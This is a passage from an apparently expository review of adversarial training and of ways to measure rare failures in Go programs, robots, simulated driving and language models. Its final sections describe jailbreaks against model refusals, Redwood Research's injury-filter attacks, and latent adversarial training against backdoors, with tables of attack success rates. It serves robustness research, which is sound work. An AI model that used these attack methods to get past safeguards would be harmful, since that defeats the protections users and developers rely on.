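KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By December 2023, the program no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against it. One used a variant of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% at 512 visits.

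KataGo's main developer added positions from both attacks to the practice games. Against the version from May 2024, the two adversaries' win rates fell to 3% and 0%. But another adversary, which the researchers trained against the May version, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. A test with only the known adversaries would have made the problem look almost solved.

The researchers also ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved program. The final program gave very different results in the three kinds of test:

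| Test | Opponent | Program's visits | Games the program lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training adversary | Adversary from the eighth round | 300 | About 3% |
| Held-out adversary | Adversary trained further, against the final program | 4,096 | 59% |
| Held-out adversary | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Held-out adversary | The same ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Held-out adversary | Another separately trained ring attack | 512 | 91% |
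| Ordinary play | The undefended program it started from | 4,096 | 66% |

The defended program had become worse at ordinary Go, although it had trained for longer than the undefended one. The adversaries may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also simplified other parts of KataGo's training.

The defence did help, because it made attacks take more computation. The original adversary reached its 97% win rate after about 2,200 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The adversary in the second row of the table won only 59% after about 7,300 GPU-days. A held-out win rate therefore means little unless one knows how much training the adversary had.

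Some versions of the program from the middle rounds looked much harder to beat than the final one, but the last adversary beat all of them, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. An attack can fail because the attacker is weak or because the defence is good. To tell which, researchers can check whether the same attack method, with the same amount of training, beats an undefended agent.

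### How many clean episodes are enough?

The failure rate needs no adversary, only a lot of episodes. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If an agent completes $N$ episodes without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/N$. In the lane-keeping experiment of Ma and colleagues, the best driver never left the road in 500 runs under large random disturbances. That rules out only failure rates above about 0.6% under those disturbances.

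To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, and more if any failures occur:

| Failures seen | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Researchers have to choose the row in advance. If they keep extending a test until the agent passes, the 95% no longer holds.

Even an agent with half the permitted failure rate will usually fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure.

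Comparing two agents takes even more data. Suppose adversarial training halves the failure rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 30,000 episodes each, the old agent would fail six times on average and the new one three times. But in about one in five such comparisons, the new agent would fail at least as often as the old one by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 235,000 episodes per agent.

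### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Most of those episodes are wasted on situations that the agent handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues saved time by concentrating the test on situations where the agent is likely to fail. In one of their two simulated tasks, a car drives on randomly generated tracks in TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls.

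They trained five agents for each task, and the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes, longer than the humanoid's entire training, would have a 6.5% chance of containing no falls.

Predicting which poses lead to a fall is difficult when there are so few falls to learn from. But earlier versions of the same agent fail more often, and often in related situations, so Uesato and colleagues use those failures to train a predictor. Their adversarial evaluation works as follows:

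1. During the agent's training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contain, and whether the agent fails.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often. Use the remaining records to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure.
3. To search for a failure, draw 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.
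4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting conditions at random, but keep those with a high predicted probability more often than the rest. Run the agent on the ones kept, and weight the failures to correct for this selection.

The predictor needs to rank the starting conditions well, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate. If it overestimated every probability tenfold, the search would pick the same tracks and the weights would cancel the error.

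The table shows how many episodes it took on average to find one failure. The figures are medians over the five agents, including the savings, so the columns don't divide exactly:

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the guided search. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the guided search was 61 times faster overall.

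The researchers also tried a simpler method, repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid, this took 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one of the five, it found none because the agent had learned to handle all those poses. That agent could still fall from others, so its success on known failures was misleading, as KataGo's had been.

### Turning a biased test into an unbiased estimate

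Finding one failure shows only that the failure rate is above zero. Estimating the rate requires importance sampling, which oversamples the cases of interest and corrects for this with weights like CeSoR's:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting condition of episode $i$, $P(x_i)$ is its probability in ordinary use, $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.

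Suppose 1% of tracks are wet, and a car crashes on 1% of wet tracks and never on dry ones. Its crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random test of 1,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including a crash. If half the test episodes use wet tracks instead, the test will produce about five crashes. Wet tracks are then 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.1 crashes in 1,000 episodes, or 1 in 10,000.

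The estimate is right on average for any $Q$, as long as every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of appearing in the test, but how much it varies depends on $Q$. Uesato and colleagues prove that it varies least when the test oversamples each condition in proportion to the square root of its true failure probability. A track with a 1% chance of a crash should therefore be oversampled ten times as much as a track with a 0.01% chance.

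Guided testing needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure.

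Estimates accurate only to within a factor of three could also rank two agents in the wrong order, even if one fails eight times as often as the other. Showing that training has halved the failure rate would need a far more precise test.

The method is more obviously useful for rejecting bad agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version that was over three times as safe as the one random testing would choose on average. The failure rate had not fallen steadily during training, and taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

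### When the predictor misses failures

The predictor can learn only from the failures of earlier versions. Suppose the early humanoids all fell because they started with their feet too close together, and the final one falls only when its arms start in an unusual position. The predictor would then direct the test towards poses the final agent can handle. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

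Importance sampling corrects for this in theory, but the correction may almost never appear in practice. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in 1% of tunnels, and 1% of tracks have tunnels, so its true crash rate is 2 in 10,000. The predictor wrongly rates tunnels as safe, and the test includes one only once in 10,000 episodes. If each test has 1,000 episodes, 999 out of 1,000 tests will have no tunnel crash, and their estimates will be around 1 in 10,000. In the remaining test, a single tunnel crash will count as 100 crashes and raise the estimate to about 10%. The average over all tests is correct, but nearly every test gives an estimate of about half the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

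A common precaution is to draw part of the test from ordinary conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does it for language models. If half the test is ordinary, no failure can count more than double, so a tunnel crash would distort the estimate less. But 1,000 episodes would still include only about five tunnels, with a 5% chance of a crash in any of them.

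Limiting the weights therefore stops the estimate from jumping, but doesn't account for the missing failures. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. Their method guarantees that the estimate has finite variance, but they warn that this does not ensure a stable result with a fixed number of samples.

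Uesato and colleagues' method also controls only the starting condition. If a fall depends mostly on chance events later in the episode, all starting poses are about equally dangerous, and choosing among them helps little. Like ACReL's adversary, the method can't reveal failures in conditions the simulator leaves out.

The predictor's coverage seems to have been good in Uesato and colleagues' experiments. They compared its estimates with failure rates measured over 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and the estimates approached those rates quickly. Few researchers can run enough episodes to make this check for an agent that fails very rarely. As a safeguard that requires less testing, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided test and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of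 testing, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for random testing to find.

### Measuring failure rates of robots in 2026

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to an agent that is still being improved. The agent is a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk over bumps and hollows. A small network predicts from the robot's state and the terrain ahead whether the robot is about to fail. The researchers use these predictions to select difficult terrain for training a specialist policy, which takes over from the original policy when the predicted risk is high.

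They tested each system in about 120,000 episodes with extra difficult terrain, then weighted the results to estimate the ordinary failure rate, which fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 episodes. In an ordinary test of that length, the original policy would have failed about 43 times. In this test, it failed in 681 episodes where the new system succeeded and succeeded in 335 where the new system failed. These counts come from deliberately difficult terrain, so they don't give ordinary failure rates, but they show that the new system introduced failures of its own.

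This is some of the most direct evidence that training on difficult cases can reduce a failure rate that is already below 1 in 1,000. The evidence is weaker, however, because He and colleagues use the same predictor to choose the training terrain, decide when the specialist takes over, and choose the test terrain. If the predictor wrongly rates some terrain as safe, the specialist will get little practice on it and seldom take over there, and the test will seldom include it. The test also includes some randomly chosen terrain, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

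Their other experiments show that a policy trained on hard cases can become worse overall. On two sets of simulated tasks for robot arms, LIBERO and RoboTwin, the specialists on their own failed more often than the original policies:

| Tasks | Original policy | Specialist alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin | 14.40% | 16.30% | 13.30% |

The combined system did best because the original policy still handled the easier cases. In the same 1,000 RoboTwin episodes, the combined system avoided 19 of the original policy's failures and added eight new ones. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time.

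He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, with wide 95% intervals of 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%. Because the weights were very unequal, the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would carry about as much information, was only 12.4. Weighting can make a small physical test more useful, but this test provides no evidence about failures on the scale of 1 in 10,000.

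### What a convincing comparison must report

Researchers should define the catastrophe and the ordinary conditions before they see any results, then report the number of failures and episodes for every trained agent. They need more than one agent per method, because the five driving agents of Uesato and colleagues failed at rates from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,700, and comparing one agent per method could therefore show a thirteenfold difference unrelated to the training method. If researchers select the best version of each agent, they should use different episodes for the selection and the reported results.

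The comparison should include an agent trained without an adversary and one trained with random disturbances, each given as much simulation as the protagonist and adversary used together. Running all the agents from the same starting conditions makes the differences between them less noisy. The results should also include the average return and the share of completed tasks, to expose overcautious agents, and the severity of the failures, since an agent could crash half as often but at twice the speed.

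Researchers who test with held-out adversaries need to train new ones against each finished agent, preferably several with different starting parameters and at least one with a different kind of disturbance. They should report how much training these adversaries had and how well the same procedure works against an undefended agent. If they use importance sampling, they should publish the effective sample size, the largest weights and the results of a purely random test.

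Suppose five agents trained with an adversary crash 12 times in 600,000 ordinary episodes, while five trained with random disturbances crash 60 times in another 600,000. Suppose also that every agent in the first group crashes less often than every agent in the second. If both groups complete the task equally often and their crashes are equally severe, this would be good evidence that the adversary made crashes rarer under those conditions, even if a new adversary could still defeat all ten agents.

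## Does adversarial training reduce crashes in simulated traffic?

Studies of simulated traffic come closer than most to the comparison just described, because several count collisions in both ordinary and adversarial scenes. Their adversaries also resemble real dangers more closely than RARARL's, which briefly took over the protagonist's own car on a racing track. In the newer studies, the adversary controls other road users, and the protagonist is a driving policy that must handle cars cutting in or blocking its way.

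### Turning other drivers into adversaries

Such an adversary usually starts from a recording of real traffic and changes the path of a nearby vehicle. AlignADV, the method in *From Attacks to Curricula*, uses a network that forecasts traffic. The network sees the first second of a nine-second scene and proposes 32 paths that the vehicle might take next. If one ignores uncertainty about the protagonist's own route, the method picks the path $x$ with the highest value of

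$$P(x)\times P(\text{collision}\mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability of the path in normal traffic. Suppose a sudden swerve would cause a collision 90% of the time, but the forecaster gives it a probability of only 0.1%. A late cut-in would cause a collision 30% of the time and has a probability of 2%. The products are 0.0009 and 0.006, so the adversary cuts in.

This keeps the attacks close to normal driving, but real crashes often begin with abnormal driving. Recordings of everyday traffic contain almost no crashes, so a forecaster trained on them may assign a drunk driver's path almost no probability. *RCG* (2025) therefore scores generated scenes with a model also trained on real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulated crashes are still biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and which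 kinds of crash are common.

### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

A traffic adversary can create crashes that no driver could avoid. If a van swerves into the policy's car from the next lane and every response gets the same penalty, the policy can't learn which response is better. With enough such scenes, it may learn to drive too cautiously everywhere.

Even a plausible attacker path can leave the protagonist no escape, so AlignADV tests each candidate path with a rule-based expert driver. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. AlignADV then pairs solvable and unsolvable paths from the same scene and trains the forecaster to make the solvable one more likely, using direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training.

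Among roughly 15,000 generated scenes, the number the expert could not solve fell from 606 to 20. The scenes stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after. But the expert has access to every other vehicle's future path, so it can brake before a real driver could see the danger. Some scenes it solves may be impossible for any driver without that information. The expert also follows its lane and responds only by braking or accelerating, so it may reject scenes that a driver could solve by swerving.

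Near misses avoid the problem, because they show that escape is possible. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) adapts RARL's alternating training so that the adversary's car produces near misses for the protagonist to evade. Near misses are also far more common than crashes. Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity test facility at the University of Michigan, estimates that simulated testing produces a thousand near misses per crash, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026).

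### The closed loop

Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which a new failure appears after the policy is trained on another. The adversary therefore has to change as the policy changes. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests both training on scenes generated in advance and a closed loop in which the adversary responds to the policy's latest drives.

AlignADV's loop runs for a million simulation steps:

1. Every 25,000 steps, predict the current policy's chance of success in each scene of a library, which at first contains only recordings.
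2. Draw a scene from the library, favouring those with a low predicted chance of success.
3. Decide at random whether to attack. The probability of an attack rises from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training. In an attack, give one vehicle a new path that endangers the current policy, and add the new scene to the library.
4. Let the policy drive through the scene, and update it from the results.
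5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved policy. Keep at most five adversarial versions of each recording, and drop the oldest first.

The sampling weight in step 2 is one minus the predicted chance of success, so a scene with a 20% chance comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. Without the solvability training, this rule would keep selecting scenes in which no policy could succeed.

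Running every scene to measure the policy's skill would take too long, so a separate network predicts that skill from the policy's actions in 149 fixed situations and its behaviour in the scene itself. In the 10% of scenes where the network predicted failure most strongly, the policy failed 88.5% of the time.

### A traffic predictor as the adversary

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) turns the traffic predictor into the adversary. The predictor is a world model, a network that simulates how a scene will develop. It learned from a million scenes in nuPlan, a dataset and simulator of real driving, and it builds each road user's path from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds text from words.

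Their method, adversarial world modelling (AWM), labels each road user as either background or attacker. Background vehicles behave as in ordinary traffic, while attackers learn to lower the protagonist's score for progress and safety. Attackers use the same set of movements as other road users. If an attacker's move would require an implausible jump, leave the map or hit a fixed object, a check in the full simulator replaces it with an ordinary move.

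The adversary can use at most two attackers per scene. To measure each one's contribution, the method replays the scene with that attacker switched back to background traffic. Suppose the protagonist scores 0.95 in ordinary traffic, 0.80 against attacker A alone, 0.90 against B alone and 0.50 against both. B does little damage by itself, but adding it to A lowers the score by 0.30, so B gets substantial credit. Another network estimates the probability that a second attacker would do extra damage, and the simulator uses two attackers only if this probability is high enough.

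Nie and colleagues first train the adversary to attack Plan-R1, an existing planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path). They then freeze the adversary and train a copy of Plan-R1 against it. The adversary still responds to what the car does in each scene, but it does not learn new attacks as the planner improves, so this is only one round of the loop.

Training the planner and adversary at the same time did worse than training the planner against a frozen adversary. It used 2.35 times as much computing time, one of its three runs failed, and the planner scored 78.3 instead of 80.1 on nuPlan's hard scenes. But a planner trained against any frozen adversary may remain vulnerable to new attacks.

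### How the CVaR weight works

In the second stage, the planner practises each scene with ordinary traffic, with one attacker and with two. For the two attacks, the method measures regret, which here means how much worse the new planner scores than the original Plan-R1 under the same attack. It then applies CVaR to these two outcomes. If the attack with the higher regret has probability $\mu$, its weight in training is

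$$w=\min\left(1,\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

and the other attack gets $1-w$. Nie and colleagues use a tail level τ of 0.25.

Suppose the two-car attack has a probability of 10% and a regret of 2, while the one-car attack has a regret of 0.2. An ordinary average gives the two-car attack a weight of 0.1, for an average regret of 0.38. With τ = 0.25, CVaR gives it a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, for a result of 0.92. This is four times the ordinary weight, the maximum increase of 1/τ. If the attack's probability were 50%, its weight would be capped at 1, only twice the ordinary weight.

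This is a much narrower use of CVaR than averaging over the worst drives. The probability $\mu$ comes from the network that decides whether to add a second attacker, so it does not measure how often two drivers endanger a car on real roads. The weighting also applies separately within each scene, and a scene with a terrible outcome gets no more weight than any other.

Regret can also differ from severity. If both planners crash in the two-car attack, the regret there may be zero, so a slight loss of progress in the one-car attack counts as worse, even though the crash is far more serious. This could happen early in training because the two planners start out identical.

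### Better scores, slower driving

Nie and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan and on InterPlan, which adds difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. In reactive tests, the other vehicles respond to the protagonist. PDM-Closed is an older planner that relies on hand-written rules.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After AWM training | PDM-Closed |
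|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan hard, not reactive | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| nuPlan hard, reactive | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| nuPlan random, not reactive | 91.23 | 91.24 | 90.05 |
| nuPlan random, reactive | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

The new planner's largest gain over Plan-R1 is on InterPlan-LongTail, a set of 80 scenes Nie and colleagues built in which pedestrians cross unexpectedly. The hand-written rules still did better there and on the full InterPlan benchmark. Flow Planner, another learned planner, also beat the new planner on InterPlan, scoring 61.82.

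The CVaR weighting seems to explain the improvement on hard scenes. Two versions trained without it scored 76.80 and 77.40 in the non-reactive test, no better than Plan-R1. But the weighting hardly affected collisions in random scenes, where the collision score was 98.1 with it and 97.9 without it (higher is better).

Another part of the method mattered more in ordinary traffic, where the planner loses reward during training if it scores well below Plan-R1 or behaves very differently from it. Without these penalties, the planner scored slightly higher on hard scenes, but its collision score in random scenes fell from 98.1 to 96.4. This nearly doubled the shortfall from a perfect score, which suggests that adversarial training without such penalties can make ordinary driving more dangerous.

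A separate test on the hard scenes shows what the planner gave up. Here the world model controlled the other vehicles, first as ordinary traffic and then with attackers:

| Traffic | Planner | Collision score | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plan-R1 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary | After AWM training | 93.4 | 83.6 | 95.2 |
| With attackers | Plan-R1 | 88.2 | 82.8 | 98.2 |
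| With attackers | After AWM training | 91.5 | 79.1 | 96.0 |

The new planner collided less even without attackers, but it made less progress and drove less smoothly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from driving more slowly. The combined score still rose from 75.9 to 77.7 in ordinary traffic, so under the benchmark's weighting, the reduction in collisions outweighed the losses in progress and smoothness.

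The adversary itself caused few crashes. Across seven planners, it lowered the average combined score from 70.2 to 67.5, mainly by reducing progress and the time left before a possible collision. Collision scores changed little, and two planners collided less under attack. Like the adversary that slows a car on every lap instead of making it crash, this one limits how much practice the planner gets with severe failures.

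### Collision rates in ordinary and adversarial scenes

Four other studies give collision rates or changes in them. *From Attacks to Curricula* and *LLM-attacker* (2025), which uses large language models to help generate attacks, train policies on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars and test them on other recordings. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *CriticalScenes* (2026) instead give existing driving systems extra training on generated scenes. They then test these systems in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous encounters. In the table, each arrow runs from the system without adversarial training to the one with it:

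| Study | Training and test | Ordinary scenes | Adversarial or staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Attacks to Curricula* | 382 training scenes, 98 test scenes | 18.7% → 11.8% | 40.3% → 31.4% |
| *LLM-attacker* | 385 training scenes, 100 test scenes | Roughly halved | Roughly halved |
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | Unchanged | 28.0% → 12.2% |
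| The same study | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | – | 37.5% → 19.2% |
| *CriticalScenes* | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | – | 52.7% → 28.2% |
| The same study | UniAD, NeuroNCAP | – | 66.7% → 65.2% |

The two Waymo studies provide the best evidence that crashes can fall in ordinary traffic too. AlignADV's policy also completed more of its route in ordinary scenes than the policy trained only on recordings (79.3% compared with 73.7%), so standing still does not explain its lower crash rate.

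Much of that improvement came from the choice of training scenes. An earlier adversarial method that ignores solvability lowered the crash rate in ordinary scenes from 18.7% to 16.0%. Making the attacks solvable lowered it to 14.8%, and also favouring scenes where the current policy was likely to fail lowered it to 11.8%. The gain from solvability alone could be chance, because crash rates varied between training runs with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.6 points for the two methods. No version applied the final sampling rule to recordings alone, so the experiment does not show how much a policy could have gained from practising difficult recordings without an adversary.

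Crashes are also far from rare with these policies. A crash rate of 11.8% in nine-second scenes is about one crash every 76 seconds of driving. If the other vehicles follow recorded paths without reacting, real drivers would prevent some of these crashes.

The tests are too small to measure rare failures, even with a much better policy. *Adv-BMT* and *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also use about 100 scenes of each kind. A policy that drove through 100 scenes without a crash could still have a crash rate of up to 3%. The Waymo studies also aren't fully independent, since Mei and Nie worked on both of them and on AWM.

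The NeuroNCAP results show large gains in staged dangerous situations, but not for every system. UniAD hardly improved in *CriticalScenes*, although its planned paths had improved a lot in tests on recordings. SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, even though its paths moved further from the recorded ones. How closely a system matches a human driver's recorded path is evidently a poor predictor of whether it can avoid a crash.

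Targeted attacks also helped more than generic ones. Training on scenes generated from simple rules reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 17.9%, while training on scenes aimed at its weaknesses reduced it to 12.2%. DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 38.8% after training on adversarial scenes aimed at no particular system, slightly worse than with no extra training, and 19.2% after training on targeted scenes. These results support using an adversary that responds to the protagonist, at least when the test also consists of dangerous encounters.

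The absolute rates are hard to compare between studies. SparseDrive started at 28.0% in one study and 52.7% in the other, on nominally the same benchmark, so only comparisons within each study are informative. SparseDrive's large gain on staged encounters also did not carry over to ordinary nuScenes recordings, where its collision rate was unchanged.

### Tests outside simulation

All these collision rates come from simulators. The closest result from a physical site is from Michigan, where researchers trained a vehicle's software on simulated crashes and near misses, then tested it at Mcity. University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance, but its announcement gives neither the starting failure rate nor the number of test runs, so failures could have fallen from ten to one or from a thousand to a hundred. The announcement also doesn't describe the training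 as adversarial. The result supports training on near misses, but it doesn't show whether training against an adversary that learns to attack the car would make the car safer on a real road.

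## Does adversarial training make rare failures of language models rarer?

For a language model, the adversary writes requests, and a failure is a harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for such answers, and an input that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak.

Ordinary use of a chatbot is hard to define, because people ask about almost anything and some users are adversaries who can try repeatedly. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Held-out attacks therefore resemble real use more closely for chatbots than for a delivery robot, but estimating a failure rate from their success rate also requires knowing how many users attack and how persistently.

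Failures on innocent requests matter too, because models answer so many requests. A model that answers 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million gives 100 harmful answers a day, though most tests would be too small to find even one.

### A filter for injuries in stories

An early attempt to make such failures extremely rare came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a story-writing system that was meant never to describe a character being injured. One language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and a filter discarded sentences that scored too high. An injurious sentence that passed the filter counted as a catastrophe. The classifier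 was the model trained against adversaries, most of whom were people.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt with its continuation, of which about 10% were injurious. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury and the score was below 5%. This added 1,492 training snippets.
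2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking on a word brought up replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

Other contractors then labelled the snippets and judged only 46%, 21% and 62% of them injurious in the three rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed as many of the original snippets as they had added, so that no classifier had more data than another.

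They measured how long contractors needed to find one new failure, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Attack | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The remaining failures also seemed milder. A researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the last classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

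Adversarial training did not noticeably reduce misses on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 were injurious. The first classifier missed two, and the three later ones missed three, two and two. All four used a strict threshold of about 0.2%, which also rejected around a quarter of the harmless snippets. Human raters still judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator could propose another sentence whenever one was rejected. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to this threshold, which the first classifier also used.

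### Why slower attacks need not mean fewer failures

Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. Adversarial training could have made ordinary failures several times rarer, or more common, without the test detecting it. If misses occur in about two of every 100,000 snippets, detecting a halving of that rate would take roughly 2.3 million human-labeled snippets per classifier, assuming each classifier is tested on a separate sample.

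The search times can't fill this gap, because they depend on what the contractors think of trying. Suppose a filter misses 20 kinds of euphemism for injury and the contractors know ten of them. Training on those ten could easily double the time they need to find another failure, but if most ordinary stories use the other ten, the failure rate would hardly change.

Some robustness carried over between attacks, as later classifiers caught more of the snippets written to fool earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the training probably didn't introduce its weaknesses.

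The team's later assessment was less favourable than the paper's. In a post under his username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, Ziegler writes that the team fell well short of its goal and that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to construct a snippet in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

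dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and repeated it, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets. More frequent updates would have forced the contractors to find new tricks. The contractors also had a reason to write borderline cases, because those were easiest to get past the filter, so the training data contained few severe failures.

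These choices could explain the project's weak results, so the post doesn't present those results as proof that adversarial training fails. The task is also a problem, according to the post, because a small classifier can miss an injury when it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model might fix that without any adversary. A better test would use a failure that takes skill to commit, so that a capable model only has to refrain from it.

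### Attacking a model's internal activations

All of the injury attacks had to be written by someone or something. Latent adversarial training removes this requirement by letting the adversary change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into its early layers $f$ and its remaining layers $g$. For each input $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$, the adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_i$ between them:

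$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the adversary budget.

A backdoor shows why this might help. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Nobody can try every phrase, but any trigger has to produce activations that lead to the bad behaviour, and the adversary can push the activations in that direction without knowing the phrase. The method resembles using pushes on a robot's feet to stand in for errors in a simulator, and it has a similar weakness, which is that some of the activations it produces may not correspond to any real input. The size of $\varepsilon$ also has no obvious meaning.

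Casper and colleagues compared training on latent attacks with training on attacks on the input, or on the numbers that represent the input's words. For image recognition, they measured how much training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The improvement was 68% larger with latent attacks, both against unfamiliar kinds of attack and against backdoors triggered by a small patch. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage was only about 1%. In a model that generates text, latent attacks removed the same backdoors better on one dataset and worse on another. Each method strengthened the backdoors at some settings.

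The adversary in that study only tried to increase the model's error. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. The model then learned to refuse despite the disturbance. The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta:

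| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model keeps rewriting the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Search for effective words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Search for effective words (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
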